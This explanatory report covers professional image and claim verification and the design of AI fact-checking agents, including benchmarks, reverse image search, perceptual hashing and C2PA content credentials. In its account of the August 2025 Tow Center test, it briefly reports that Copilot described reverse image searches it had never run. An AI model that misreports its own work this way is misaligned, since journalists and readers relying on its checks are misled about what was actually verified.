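# Professional verification practice and the design of AI fact-checking agents

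## The steps of professional verification

In journalism, verification means checking whether a claim is true or whether an image shows what it appears to show. Newsroom fact-checkers and open-source investigators do most of this work in public. AI agents now do parts of it too, and they do some parts much better than others.

Fact-checkers publish a verdict, with their reasons, on a statement or picture that is already circulating. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked the field since 2014. Most are small. Of the 141 organisations surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees. The network also maintains the profession's code of principles, which requires members to document and source each check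 so that others can replicate it.

Open-source investigators reconstruct events from publicly available material, such as social media posts, satellite images and public records. Di Salvo (2026), in *Turning OSINV inside the machine*, credits them with a decade of turning such material into evidence of war crimes, environmental harm and human rights abuses. The work is usually called OSINT, for "open-source intelligence", though Di Salvo notes that journalists increasingly avoid the phrase because it sounds military. Open-source investigation and journalism overlap, since large newsrooms run their own visual investigation teams. Investigators who expect their findings to reach a court also have a stricter standard, the Berkeley Protocol.

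### Five questions about a photograph

The best-known checklist comes from First Draft, a former organisation that trained journalists to check online material. Its visual verification guide for photos (First Draft, 2017) lists five questions to ask about any eyewitness picture and grades the possible answers on a traffic-light scale from red to green. The table gives the two ends of each scale. The EXIF data mentioned in the table is information that a camera writes into an image file, such as the time of the shot.

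| Element | Question | Weakest answer | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Is this the original version? | A reverse image search (searching with an image instead of words) finds identical photos from before the event | The source sent it directly, and the newsroom has spoken to them |
| Source | Who took it? | It came from an anonymous email or chat number | The source answered questions, and the answers fit the EXIF data, weather reports and their online footprint |
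| Date | When did they take it? | The sender is anonymous and the file has no EXIF data | EXIF data and other checks together confirm the time |
| Location | Where did they take it? | The file has no location data and the picture has no visual clues | The source named other landmarks in view, and online maps show them |
| Motivation | Why did they take it? | Nobody knows who the photographer is | The photographer confirmed the circumstances |

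Four of the five strongest answers depend on talking to the person behind the picture, so however well an agent searches, it cannot get those four if it can only search and read.

As First Draft explained to Poynter (2015), a picture that is green on all five checks is good to publish. A picture from social media is probably red if nobody has spoken to its source and nobody can confirm its place and date, and publishing it would be very unwise. Most pictures fall in between, with some checks more certain than others. First Draft's training material describes a checker who is certain of having the original but only 60% certain of when and where someone took it. In such cases, it advises being open about which parts are known.

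*Verifying Online Information* (Urbani, 2019), First Draft's longer guide, gives each of the five elements its own chapter. Provenance comes first because the other answers depend on it. First Draft warns that anyone working from a copy may also get the poster, date, place and motive wrong. The word "provenance" is also used more broadly to cover who made an item, when, with what, and how it reached the person checking it. The source can also be misidentified. If somebody in Cairo films an event and sends the video to a friend in Paris who posts it, the friend is the uploader, but the eyewitness in Cairo is the source. The timestamp on the post gives the time of the upload, which does not establish when the video was filmed.

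Before any of the five checks, a checker should find out whether the event happened at all. If a video shows long queues at Chicago's O'Hare airport, the checker should look for reports of trouble there before spending an hour on the account that posted the video.

### Authentication, verification and transparency

People often use "fact-checking" for several different jobs. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Holding the Line*, a July 2026 report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, separate three of them:

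- Authentication means establishing that an item is what someone says it is, for example that a photograph came from a camera and not from an image generator. The idea parallels a rule of evidence in US federal courts.
- Verification means establishing that what the item supposedly shows is true. The usual method is to compare several sources of information.
- Transparency means letting the audience see how the work was done and what interests lie behind it. Some newsrooms add "How We Reported This" boxes or link to the raw documents.

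Their example is a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school. An Agence France-Presse caption carried by Channels TV (2026) confirms that the school is in Peduel, an Israeli settlement in the occupied West Bank, not in Israel as the report says. Showing that the photograph is real takes considerable work, and it does not establish whether the object in it is part of an Iranian missile.

In the original New York Times story, *A missile fragment in a schoolyard* (Shaar-Yashuv, 2026), establishing where an image was taken and establishing who fired the missile required different sources. Shaar-Yashuv spoke to Meitar Cohen, a teaching assistant at the school, who thought the image of the fragment was AI-generated when someone texted it to Cohen. Cohen's daughter, a third grader, recognised the place immediately. This was good evidence about the setting that no search engine could have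 supplied, but it had no bearing on who fired the missile. For that, the story relied on Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear nonproliferation expert at the Middlebury Institute, who identified the remnants as those of a Ghadr or Emad, two variants of an Iranian ballistic missile.

Professionals get into trouble when they draw conclusions that the footage cannot support. Columbia Journalism Review recounts the coverage of an explosion in Gaza that reportedly killed hundreds of people. Footage of the blast could not show who was responsible, but visual investigation teams at major newsrooms and independent organisations published findings anyway. Some of these findings contradicted each other, and corrections and editors' notes followed.

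Conversely, doubtful footage can show a real event. *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* (Reuters Institute, December 2025), by three authors from the human rights video organisation WITNESS, describes a video that went viral in June 2025, showing a strike on a street in Tajirish, Iran. Some fact-checkers matched the buildings to the real street and declared the video genuine, while specialists in AI detection found signs of manipulation. Nobody disputed the strike itself, which other evidence documented well.

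Whether an image is AI-generated and whether the event it shows happened are separate questions. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test collection of 10,174 images built on that principle. A generated image counts as "supported" if the situation it shows matches the factual record, and an image can count as "refuted" whether it came from a camera or a generator.

### How a fact-checking agent works

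A fact-checking agent is a language model that runs a check with little or no human direction between steps. It has access to tools, which are programs it can call, such as a search engine. Designs differ, but most of them repeat a short loop:

1. Plan. The model writes a short piece of reasoning about what it still needs to find out.
2. Call a tool. It picks one action, say a web search or a reverse image search.
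3. Read. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the history of the check, which the model reads before its next step.
4. Decide whether to continue. If the evidence looks too thin and the budget allows, the model goes back to planning.
5. Write a verdict, with an explanation that cites the evidence.

EviScene gives the model three groups of tools. The first group inspects the picture by zooming in on a region, reading text or counting objects. The second searches the web for pages and images. The third opens source pages and compares the picture with reference images. The model decides the order in which it uses the tools, so after finding a name on a web page, it can look again at a badge or sign that had seemed unimportant. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design for text claims, with only two tools, one to search and one to visit a page, and a limit of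 30 calls.

Knowing when to stop searching is hard. AgentFact, the agent presented in *RW-Post* (2026), gives its provisional verdict a confidence score and searches again if the score is low. This only helps if the scores are calibrated, because an overconfident agent stops too early. In a calibrated agent, verdicts given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

The choice of permitted verdicts matters too. OpenFC allows four: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information. The last is a form of abstention and does not imply that the claim is false. EviScene must answer "supported" or "refuted" every time, which makes scoring easier but fits poorly with First Draft's graded answers.

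Wang, Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,527 images, with the loop and by simply showing the model the picture and asking. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's success rates on supported and refuted images, and the share of answers that passed a strict test of whether the stated evidence was sufficient. The loop changed balanced accuracy by between −0.2 and +6.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and raised the share of answers with sufficient evidence by between 27 and 47 points. For GPT-5.5, balanced accuracy rose from 75.87% to 78.13%, and the share with sufficient evidence rose from 3.67% to 50.49%.

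The models already guessed fairly well without the tools, which mostly gave them evidence to support their guesses. That evidence matters more than better guesses to a profession that requires replicable checks, although about half of GPT-5.5's answers still fell short on it. Replication also requires an audit trail, a stored record of the agent's searches, tool calls, results and decisions that lets another person retrace the check.

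### Perform, audit or hand off

An agent can have one of three roles in any step. It can **perform** the step, **audit** it by checking how a person or another agent did it, or **hand it off** to a person, ideally with whatever it has found so far.

An agent's role depends on the step, so it can have several roles in one check. With the Peduel photograph, it might search for earlier copies itself, audit a colleague's match between the schoolyard and a satellite image, and leave identifying the missile to someone who can telephone a weapons expert.

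In OpenFC's training, for example, a stronger model, GPT-5.1, audited a mid-sized model as it worked through claims. From the second step onwards, GPT-5.1 reviewed each proposed step before the software carried it out. It checked whether the reasoning followed from the evidence, whether the tool call was valid and had a purpose, and whether a proposed verdict had enough support. GPT-5.1 never saw the correct answer. It could keep a step or revise it, and when it found a verdict unsupported, it revised the reasoning and made the mid-sized model decide again.

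This is much less work than redoing the check, but the reviewer saw only the claim, the previous step with its result, and the new proposal. It would have had trouble noticing that the first model had missed a source five steps earlier. Wang and colleagues also threw out every run whose final verdict was wrong, regardless of the reviewer's approval.

Handing off a case is different from abstaining. When an agent answers "not enough information", the check ends there unless someone has arranged for a person to pick up the case. This is easy to overlook in benchmark results, where an abstention is one more label, but in a newsroom somebody still has to decide whether to publish.

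### Why the question matters now

False material is now easy to produce but still slow to check. Schellmann and colleagues expect checking to become even slower, because the sources reporters used to check against, such as websites, public records and voices on the phone, can now be faked too. They also point to the "liar's dividend," meaning that anyone can easily dismiss a true report as AI-generated.

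*AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), covers 1,605 articles that 38 fact-checking organisations in EDMO's network published in December 2025. EDMO classed 252 of them, about 16%, as dealing with content made or altered with AI, a record at the time.

The public has also started asking chatbots to check claims. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from X users asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to check a post. These were a 10% sample of matching requests over two months, so the full number was probably close to half a million. When Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link.

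About 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image or video was authentic. That figure is probably too low, because Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct". Their search would have missed "is this image real?", which NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) gives as a typical question to Grok.

Professional fact-checkers commonly use AI tools, but few expect AI to take the lead. In the International Fact-Checking Network's February 2026 survey, 53.3% of organisations had integrated AI tools into their work. 73% expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and 5.8% expected it to lead, down from 12.9% a year earlier.

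Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, thinks the change from manual to AI-driven fact-checking has already happened. He wrote *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) in November, after running a new agent overnight on 82 photos. He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely batched, AI-driven process, though the output still "requires human validation".

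The WITNESS piece, written for the Reuters Institute a year earlier, argues that AI should supplement open-source investigation, not replace it. It argues that a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, which undermines the principle that anyone should be able to repeat a check. It also calls for people with local knowledge to lead investigations, and notes that courts typically rely on human investigators to testify about how they reached their findings.

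Both sides keep a person involved, and they disagree mostly about whether that person should review finished checks in bulk or lead the investigation and use AI for parts of it. Some of the WITNESS objections rest on how 2025 models behaved, so better models could weaken them. The objection about testimony does not depend on the model's ability, because someone still has to explain the method in court and answer questions about it.

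## Tracing an image or claim to its first appearance

To find where a picture came from, a checker starts by looking for earlier copies. If a photograph that supposedly shows this week's flood was already online in 2019, the claim is false and the check can often stop there. An older copy may also have a caption, a date and a photographer's name, which tend to disappear as people save and repost the file.

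A checker learns much less from failing to find an older copy. The picture may be new, or older copies may exist in places the search did not cover. People and AI agents both make a mistake when they treat a failed search as evidence about the picture.

### Searching for older copies

The main tool for tracing an image is reverse image search, which returns pages that contain the same picture or similar ones. Search engines have different strengths. In an example in MCSI's *Performing Reverse Image Searches* (2022), TinEye searched 55.3 billion images, found 30 results, and let the user filter for the oldest exact match. Yandex also looks for slightly altered versions and lets the user search with one area of the picture, which helps when someone has added a caption or pasted two photographs together.

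The oldest match is only the oldest copy in that engine's index, so it is worth repeating the search on other engines. The checker also has to open the page, because a page dated 2015 may contain a picture added last week.

For a video, the checker first extracts keyframes, a few stills that together cover every shot. A one-minute clip at 25 frames per second has 1,500 frames, but nearly all are almost identical to their neighbours, so one still per shot is usually enough. The best stills show something distinctive, like a shopfront or a face, and have no subtitles. If the clip is a compilation, different keyframes can lead to different original videos.

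To trace a text claim, the checker searches for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks, restricts the results to earlier and earlier dates, and follows links back until a page gives no further source. A quotation may turn out to come from a satirical site, or a statistic from a report that counted something else.

Image searches have become less predictable. *No Exact Matches Found* (Hunter, 2026), written for the training company OSINT Combine, describes a September 2026 test with a photograph of Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. Google Lens reported no exact matches and suggested the picture might be unique. Google's AI Mode, which answers in prose, confidently gave the wrong location. Yandex found the same file in three sizes on several websites.

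Hunter thinks that exact matching still works, but that the tools now try to describe or identify a scene before they establish whether the picture appears elsewhere. Google has since gone further in this direction, and *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in November that a Lens button in Google's image results now takes the user to a follow-up question for its AI. An agent that uses such a tool may receive a guess about the scene instead of the list of copies it needs. The agent should record which engine and mode it used, because a "no match" result applies only to the index searched, on the day of the search.

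Public engines cover only publicly accessible pages they have indexed. Investigators who need to search elsewhere can build their own index. *The Indicator Guide to building your own reverse image search engine* (Jhaveri, 2026) explains how to do this for images or videos on an ordinary computer, without sending the data to anyone. Jhaveri, a reporter with the BBC's Eye Investigations team, has used the method on pictures collected from Russian social media sites to identify soldiers fighting in Ukraine. Searching the index narrows a huge collection to a small set, which a person then looks through.

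### Looking for an existing fact-check

Someone may already have fully checked the image or claim. Many fact-checkers tag their articles with ClaimReview, a set of machine-readable labels that give the statement, speaker, date and rating. A companion system, MediaReview, covers manipulated or misrepresented images and videos. According to Ryan, the Duke Reporters' Lab's collection of this data held more than 240,000 claims by June 2024. Fact-checkers tagged about 38,000 articles in the first five months of 2025, down from about 40,500 in the same months of 2024.

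Journalists can search these records in Google's Fact Check Explorer or through an API, which lets software query the database directly. *Mastering automated fact-checking*, a guide from Eurovision News Spotlight, a network of public broadcasters, recommends doing so at the start of an investigation. An agent can run the query as easily as a web search. Any match still needs checking. If a fact-check dates a video to 2018, the guide advises finding the 2018 original and never relying on a single automated debunk. It also warns that AI models can invent ratings, so someone should check the rating in the linked article.

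Google (2025) began phasing ClaimReview out of search results in June 2025, saying it wanted a cleaner page, and removed it from its reporting tools for website owners in September. Search results had used ClaimReview to highlight checks from organisations in many countries, including Maldita in Spain and Chequeado in Argentina. Poynter (2025) described fact-checkers as baffled by the decision.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, still tags its articles. Its *Google Search is vandalising the internet* reports that 10–15% of Google searches displayed its recent checks in a way that suggested the opposite conclusion. An agent that reads only the results page could therefore find the right fact-check and take the wrong answer from it.

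### Matching a picture and describing it

Image search engines can recognise a copy of a picture by its perceptual hash, a short code computed from the picture that stays the same, or nearly the same, when the picture still looks the same. An ordinary file checksum would not work because changing one pixel changes the whole checksum.

One simple version is dHash ("difference hash"), which Neal Krawetz developed for photo forensics. Hoyt (2017), in *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python*, describes using it to find duplicates among more than 200,000 pictures at Jetsetter, a travel company. It works like this:

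1. Convert the picture to shades of grey.
2. Shrink it to nine pixels by nine. The detail disappears and the broad pattern of light and dark remains.
3. Compare neighbouring pixels. Moving from left to right, write 1 if the next pixel is at least as bright as the last and 0 if it is darker. Eight rows with eight comparisons each give 64 bits. Comparing pixels down the columns gives another 64.
4. To compare two pictures, count the positions at which their codes differ.

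The example below uses three rows of four pixels and only the left-to-right comparisons, so each code has nine bits. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Picture | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Code | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 90, 120, 70 | 200, 150, 160, 180 | 30, 25, 80, 60 | 110 011 010 | – |
| Brightened copy | 62, 109, 141, 92 | 221, 168, 181, 199 | 48, 50, 99, 81 | 110 011 110 | 1 |
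| Unrelated picture | 180, 120, 150, 90 | 70, 110, 100, 40 | 140, 90, 130, 170 | 010 100 011 | 5 |

In the first row of the original, 90 is brighter than 40 and 120 is brighter than 90, which gives two 1s, and 70 is darker than 120, which gives a 0. Brightening the copy changed every number but hardly changed which pixel in each pair was brighter. The one flipped bit is at the start of the third row, where the two pixels were nearly equal in the original. The unrelated picture differs in five of the nine bits, about as many as expected by chance.

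Hoyt settled on treating two fingerprints as a match if they differed in no more than two of their 128 bits. With a limit of four or five, the system began to pair photographs that looked clearly different, but a strict limit misses heavily edited copies. Cropping shifts everything on the grid and mirroring reverses the left-to-right comparisons, so a fingerprint this simple can miss both kinds of copy. Checkers who suspect either one search again with a cropped or flipped version.

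A language model with only a text search engine has to describe the picture in words and search for those words. This can lead to the right event even when no copy of the picture is online, whereas a fingerprint search needs a copy to match. But it is a poor way to find one particular photograph, because thousands of others may fit the same description.

### The Tow Center test of August 2025

In August 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well chatbots could trace photographs. The Columbia Journalism Review published the results as *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (CJR, 2025). The researchers gave ten photographs by agency photojournalists to seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They asked whether each photograph was real and what its location, date and source were. All ten had been in the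 news, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) correctly gave the location, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model, did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct.

The chatbots seemed to rely on descriptions of the images, though GPT-5 sometimes did not. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a photograph of a house in Morocco damaged in the September 2023 earthquake for one of a shelled home in Ukraine. Both pictures fit the description of a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling.

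One of the ten photographs, taken by Alberto Saiz for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024, showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. Google's reverse image search found news articles that had used it, many with a photo credit. Perplexity instead used details in the picture, namely a number plate with the blue European Union band, stucco buildings with stone or brick trim typical of southern Europe, and muddy brown water like that in coverage of the Valencia floods. It then searched for the event, and after that for photographers who had covered it, and found the correct place, date and name. This was the only one of the ten pictures that Perplexity identified fully correctly.

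Grok identified many of the same clues in the picture, but it also treated the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt as a clue to the location. It narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. Since the other clues pointed to Europe, it answered that the photograph showed floods in Venice, Italy. A person would probably have ignored the shirt, because people often wear clothes with the names of faraway places. CJR found that a model that got the location wrong often got the date and photographer wrong too.

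Failed searches also led chatbots to mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones. Every chatbot did so with at least one of these photographs, and o4-mini-high did so with six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza partly because a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable outlets or photo agencies. Copilot reported reverse image searches it had never run.

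These models are now well out of date. Part of the problem was also that they lacked a reverse image search tool. GPT-5 did better partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search and returned addresses of pages with the right picture. By 2026, developers routinely gave their agents this tool.

### Caulfield's overnight run

In August 2025, Mike Caulfield told CJR that a chatbot's reasoning about a picture was often just a first draft, useful for giving the checker a clue to follow up. In November 2026, he wrote that his new agent's checks were far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do. He had built the agent over about a month and tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. He then collected 82 new photographs from X and left the agent to run on them overnight, unsupervised.

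One of the 82 posts included a picture of the actor and wrestler John Cena, apparently in public, wearing a red floral dress and pointed pumps. The agent found the original photograph, which the Australian news site *PerthNow* published on 11 February 2023. It shows Cena on the Melbourne set of the film *Ricky Stanicky* in a black T-shirt, checked miniskirt and lace-up boots. The agent listed the details the two pictures share: the paper in Cena's hand, the direction of his gaze, a truck's taillight, a white car and the pattern on a wall. It concluded from these that somebody had added the dress and shoes to the original. Readers can check this by comparing the two pictures.

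Another post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found an earlier post, from 19 November 2026, but no original photograph, so it examined the picture's content. Gomez had told an interviewer in March 2011 that she and Bieber had known each other for about two years, so they would have met around 2009. The shop display also included green Xbox copies of the game, an edition the publisher had announced for June 2005. The agent called the shopping trip fabricated and added that it was unknown who made the picture. Caulfield notes that the picture also carried SynthID, a hidden watermark that his software could not read.

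The agent traced the Cena picture to a published source but could trace the San Andreas picture only to another post. It established that the San Andreas scene was false but did not learn who made it. It kept those two findings separate, as a good checker would.

Tracing can also confirm that a picture is real and recent while undermining the claim attached to it. In *The “Model Library” Approach to Prompting* (2026), Caulfield describes a check of a photograph of Usha Vance without her wedding ring. The accompanying post asked whether something was going on between her and her husband, the US vice president. The check traced the picture to the Associated Press photographer Mark Schiefelbein, who took it on 11 November 2026 at a Veterans Day ceremony that the couple attended together. It also found an older Snopes fact-check of the same rumour, in which her spokesperson said that she sometimes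 forgets her ring.

Many of the 82 checks relied on older work in the same way. Some of the new pictures were variations on old ones, and some were identical to a picture that fact-checkers had debunked ten years earlier. Caulfield considers this normal because most fact-checking reuses earlier explanations, which can take a person an hour to find.

He gives no error rate for the run. He read all 82 checks himself and chose which ones to show, and he still asks for a person to validate the output. The closest he comes to a figure is a remark in the prompting article that models do pretty well at finding a photograph's context "nine times out of ten", while getting a thorough job every time is harder. That is a practitioner's impression, and at that rate about eight of the 82 checks would be bad. The run does show that an agent can now produce traces that impress an experienced checker, and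 can produce more of them overnight than any one person could.

### AgentFact and RW-Post

Benchmarks give the error rates that Caulfield's account lacks, though under less favourable conditions. The *RW-Post* benchmark starts from 13,000 articles that the fact-checking site Snopes published between 2017 and 2024. After filtering, its main set has 1,520 social media posts with pictures that Snopes had rated in effect true, false or unproven, and the test uses 1,268 of them.

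AgentFact, the reference system for this benchmark, uses five agents, one each to plan the check, search for text, examine the picture, reason about the evidence and write the explanation. The picture agent begins with a reverse image search. A language model sorts the results into near-duplicates, other pictures of the same event, and unrelated pictures, and the agent discards the unrelated ones. It then checks for tampering by comparing the post's picture with the remaining ones, and for a false caption by comparing the post's text with the pages where those pictures appeared. It also runs a deepfake detector.

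It is sensible to sort the results into near-duplicates of the picture and other photographs of the same event. A near-duplicate can reveal the picture's date. Another photograph can help identify the event but cannot show when the picture first appeared.

AgentFact reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for DEFAME and 42.1% for LEMMA, two earlier systems. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same design.

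On the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini was right 30.6% of the time when given only the text of the post, and 84.5% of the time when also given the evidence from the Snopes article. AgentFact used the same model but had to find its own evidence, and it scored about 27 points below the higher figure. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the Snopes evidence came from people who had already worked out the answer and kept the useful parts. The gap still suggests that this model had more trouble finding good evidence than drawing a conclusion from it.

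An agent can also reach the correct verdict without tracing the image to its source. One post claimed that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. Snopes had traced the picture to Getty Images, where the original caption identified a 2004 sentencing rally in Wenzhou for convicted criminals. AgentFact also answered "false", but its evidence was a Getty search page for stock photographs of death row inmates and general background on China's anti-corruption campaign. The benchmark's accuracy score counts this as a success, although the agent never found out what the photograph showed.

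### EviScene and EviLens

EviScene, the agent from Wang and colleagues, has stricter rules about search results. It must treat every reverse-image hit as an unverified candidate until it has opened the page or compared the two pictures. Its comparison tool has to distinguish copies of one photograph from different photographs of the same subject, and ignore harmless changes such as resizing or compression. An empty search result is not enough for a verdict of "refuted", a restriction that would have excluded GPT-5's argument about the Gaza photograph.

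The agent has 24 actions per picture, of which at most two can be reverse image searches and up to 16 can be text searches. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to run it. They first trained the model on 4,872 investigations by a much larger model, then corrected individual decisions in its own investigations. Before this training, the small model recognised 93% of refuted images but only 51% of supported ones, because it called far too many images false. Afterwards it recognised 78% of refuted images and 80% of supported ones.

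On the test set of EviLens, the accompanying benchmark, the trained agent reached 79.05% balanced accuracy. It gave a correct verdict with sufficient evidence for 52.26% of the images, the highest share of any agent compared. Gemini 3.7 Flash, used in its place, had higher balanced accuracy (81.57%) but gave a correct verdict with sufficient evidence less often (42.89%). Gemini 3.7 Flash also graded all the answers and had helped train the agent's small model, so small differences between the two warrant some caution.

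These scores measure tracing only in part. The researchers made 1,238 of the 1,527 test images with image generators for the benchmark, so those images had no earlier copy online to find. The agent could still look for records of the event in the picture, or for other photographs of it. Results were similar for the 289 images from the web, at 77.21% balanced accuracy and 50.17% with sufficient evidence.

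Both teams also switched tools off to see how much each contributed. The AgentFact figures come from an earlier version, so the full system scores slightly lower here than above.

| Missing tools | AgentFact, accuracy | EviScene, balanced accuracy | EviScene, sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 79.05% | 52.26% |
| Text search | 37.3% | 74.37% | 35.89% |
| Image search | 53.4% | 74.52% | 40.01% |
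| Page reading and image comparison | No test | 76.55% | 46.04% |

Text search contributed most in both systems, and by a wide margin in AgentFact. The image row is harder to interpret because neither experiment isolates reverse image search. The AgentFact experiment removes the whole image agent, including the tampering check and the deepfake detector, and the EviScene experiment also removes keyword searches for images. In EviScene, removing image search reduced sufficient evidence by 12 points and balanced accuracy by less than five. A system can reach the right verdict without the earlier image more easily than it can prove that verdict.

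Both tests also blocked fact-checking websites, and *RW-Post* excluded anything published on or after the date of the Snopes article. A benchmark needs these restrictions because the agent could otherwise look up the answer. But searching for an existing fact-check is one of the first things a professional would try, and many of Caulfield's successful checks depended on fact-checking sites. The benchmark scores therefore measure how well agents do without earlier fact-checks, and an agent in a newsroom should do better on recycled material.

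### Which role suits an agent

An agent should do the tracing, because the work is repetitive and people skip parts of it when they are busy. It involves trying several search engines, preparing crops and keyframes, and looking up old fact-checks. A successful trace is also quick to confirm, because a person only has to open the agent's link to the older copy, compare the two pictures and read the date. Someone should make this check for every trace that a newsroom intends to publish, because the benchmark agents often reached a correct verdict on weak evidence.

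An agent can also audit a colleague's trace. If a reporter believes that a 2021 post is the original, the agent can search the other engines for an older copy, and finding one would prove the reporter wrong.

When the agent finds nothing, it should hand the case to a person, with a list of the engines, crops and search terms it tried. That person can search a private collection or ask the uploader where the file came from. Until then, the agent should report the picture's first appearance as unknown.

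## Metadata, signed credentials, watermarks and AI detectors

When a search finds no earlier copy of a picture, the file may still hold evidence. Cameras write metadata into it, some cameras and programs sign what they record, and some AI generators add a hidden watermark. Detectors look for statistical traces of AI generation. An agent can run all these checks in a minute or two, but reporting the results correctly is harder because an empty result usually proves much less than a positive one.

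### Camera metadata

EXIF data usually includes the time of the shot, the camera model, the exposure settings and, if location is switched on, the coordinates. The format doesn't protect these entries, so anyone can change them with free software. Even without tampering, the time can be wrong because the camera's clock was set incorrectly.

Most pictures that reach a checker through social media have no EXIF data left, because platforms regularly strip it. Schellmann and colleagues note that verification experts have long asked platforms to keep the metadata attached, and that the social media companies on the steering committee of C2PA, a standard for signed metadata, have chosen not to keep it. Missing EXIF data is therefore normal in a picture from a platform and isn't evidence for or against the person who posted it. To recover the data, a checker can ask that person for the original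 file.

EXIF data is most useful when it contradicts the source's account. If a source claims to have photographed a fire this morning on a phone, but the file lists a different camera and a date two years ago, the source needs to explain the discrepancy. Agreement is weaker evidence because a careful forger would edit the entries to match, so First Draft's strongest grade for a date also requires other checks.

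### How content credentials work

Content credentials are an attempt to make such records hard to alter unnoticed. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and several newsrooms. The explainer from C2PA describes roughly the following process:

1. The camera or program records statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions. They can cover when and where the file originated, what edits someone made with which tool, and whether an AI system was involved.
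2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the content, which, unlike a perceptual hash, changes completely if a single pixel changes.
3. It lists the assertions and their hashes in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key. Assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, the technical name for a content credential.
4. It usually embeds the manifest in the file. A copy can also sit in online storage, where software can find it again through a watermark or fingerprint if someone strips the embedded one.
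5. Later, a validator checks the manifest. The contents list of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, gives the order: the signature, the time-stamp, whether the signer's credential has been revoked, the assertions, any other files that went into this one, and finally the content itself.

Suppose a forger darkens the sky in a signed photograph with ordinary software. The content no longer matches its hash, so validation fails. If he changes the date in the manifest instead, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the signed claim. He can recompute the hash, but this changes the claim and invalidates the signature, and he does not have the camera's private key to sign it again. If he signs the new version with his own key, the signature is mathematically valid, but he is not on the validator's list of trusted signers. His easiest option is to delete the manifest, which leaves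 the validator with nothing to check.

A valid credential from a trusted signer is therefore good evidence that the file has not changed since signing and that the stated device or program signed it. It does not show that the picture is true, because someone can stage a scene in front of a signing camera or point the camera at a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a depth check that can confirm the camera faced a three-dimensional subject rather than a screen. As of December 2026, Sony's system covers still photographs but not video.

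The recorded history may also have gaps. If someone crops a signed photograph in a program that ignores C2PA and then opens it in one that supports the standard, the second program can sign the cropped version. The new signer implicitly vouches for a crop that the manifest does not list. A failed check is also ambiguous, because harmless resizing in a program without C2PA support breaks the match, as a forgery would.

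Few photographs have credentials yet, so a checker can infer very little from a missing one, although that may change. In September 2026 Apple announced a feature for the iPhone 18 Pro that signs photo data when the photo is taken. Gregory (2026) welcomed it in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, after arguing for something similar with colleagues at WITNESS for more than a decade.

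### Signed, not encrypted

Schellmann and colleagues mistakenly describe the C2PA manifest as encrypted. It is signed, which leaves the content readable and lets anyone check with a public key that nobody has altered it. Encryption would hide the content from anyone without a key, so a reporter who believes that the manifest is encrypted may assume that the location inside it is safe.

Schellmann and colleagues warn that publishing a full manifest could reveal the location of an anonymous source or the reporter, and that authoritarian governments could use manifests to track journalists. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, describes a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her distributors require C2PA-enabled software, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed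 it. The software could reveal her identity even though she used no AI.

C2PA's explainer describes a human rights organisation that limits the risk by removing a witness's details with an editing program that supports credentials. Some newsrooms instead send photographers into hostile places with cameras that do not sign pictures. Those pictures then appear as unverified next to signed ones, so a credential can be missing because someone's safety was being protected.

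Schellmann and colleagues also describe a news organisation that pioneered the use of C2PA but relies on other companies' software to import, edit, archive and publish its photographs. The import software stripped the manifests until the newsroom persuaded the vendor to fix it. When the archive vendor later moved to a cloud system, staff thought the manifests had disappeared again, but they were intact. The publishing system still did not support C2PA by July 2026, so the newsroom could keep manifests for its own use but lost them at publication. Readers would therefore have to take its word for the chain of custody.

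Some vendors are adding support for the C2PA standard. blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) reported in September that Fotoware, a Norwegian maker of archive software, had done so. That would help with the archive, but the newsroom's last obstacle was its publishing system. An agent that finds no credential on a news photograph may be looking at a version that came out of such a system.

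### Watermarks

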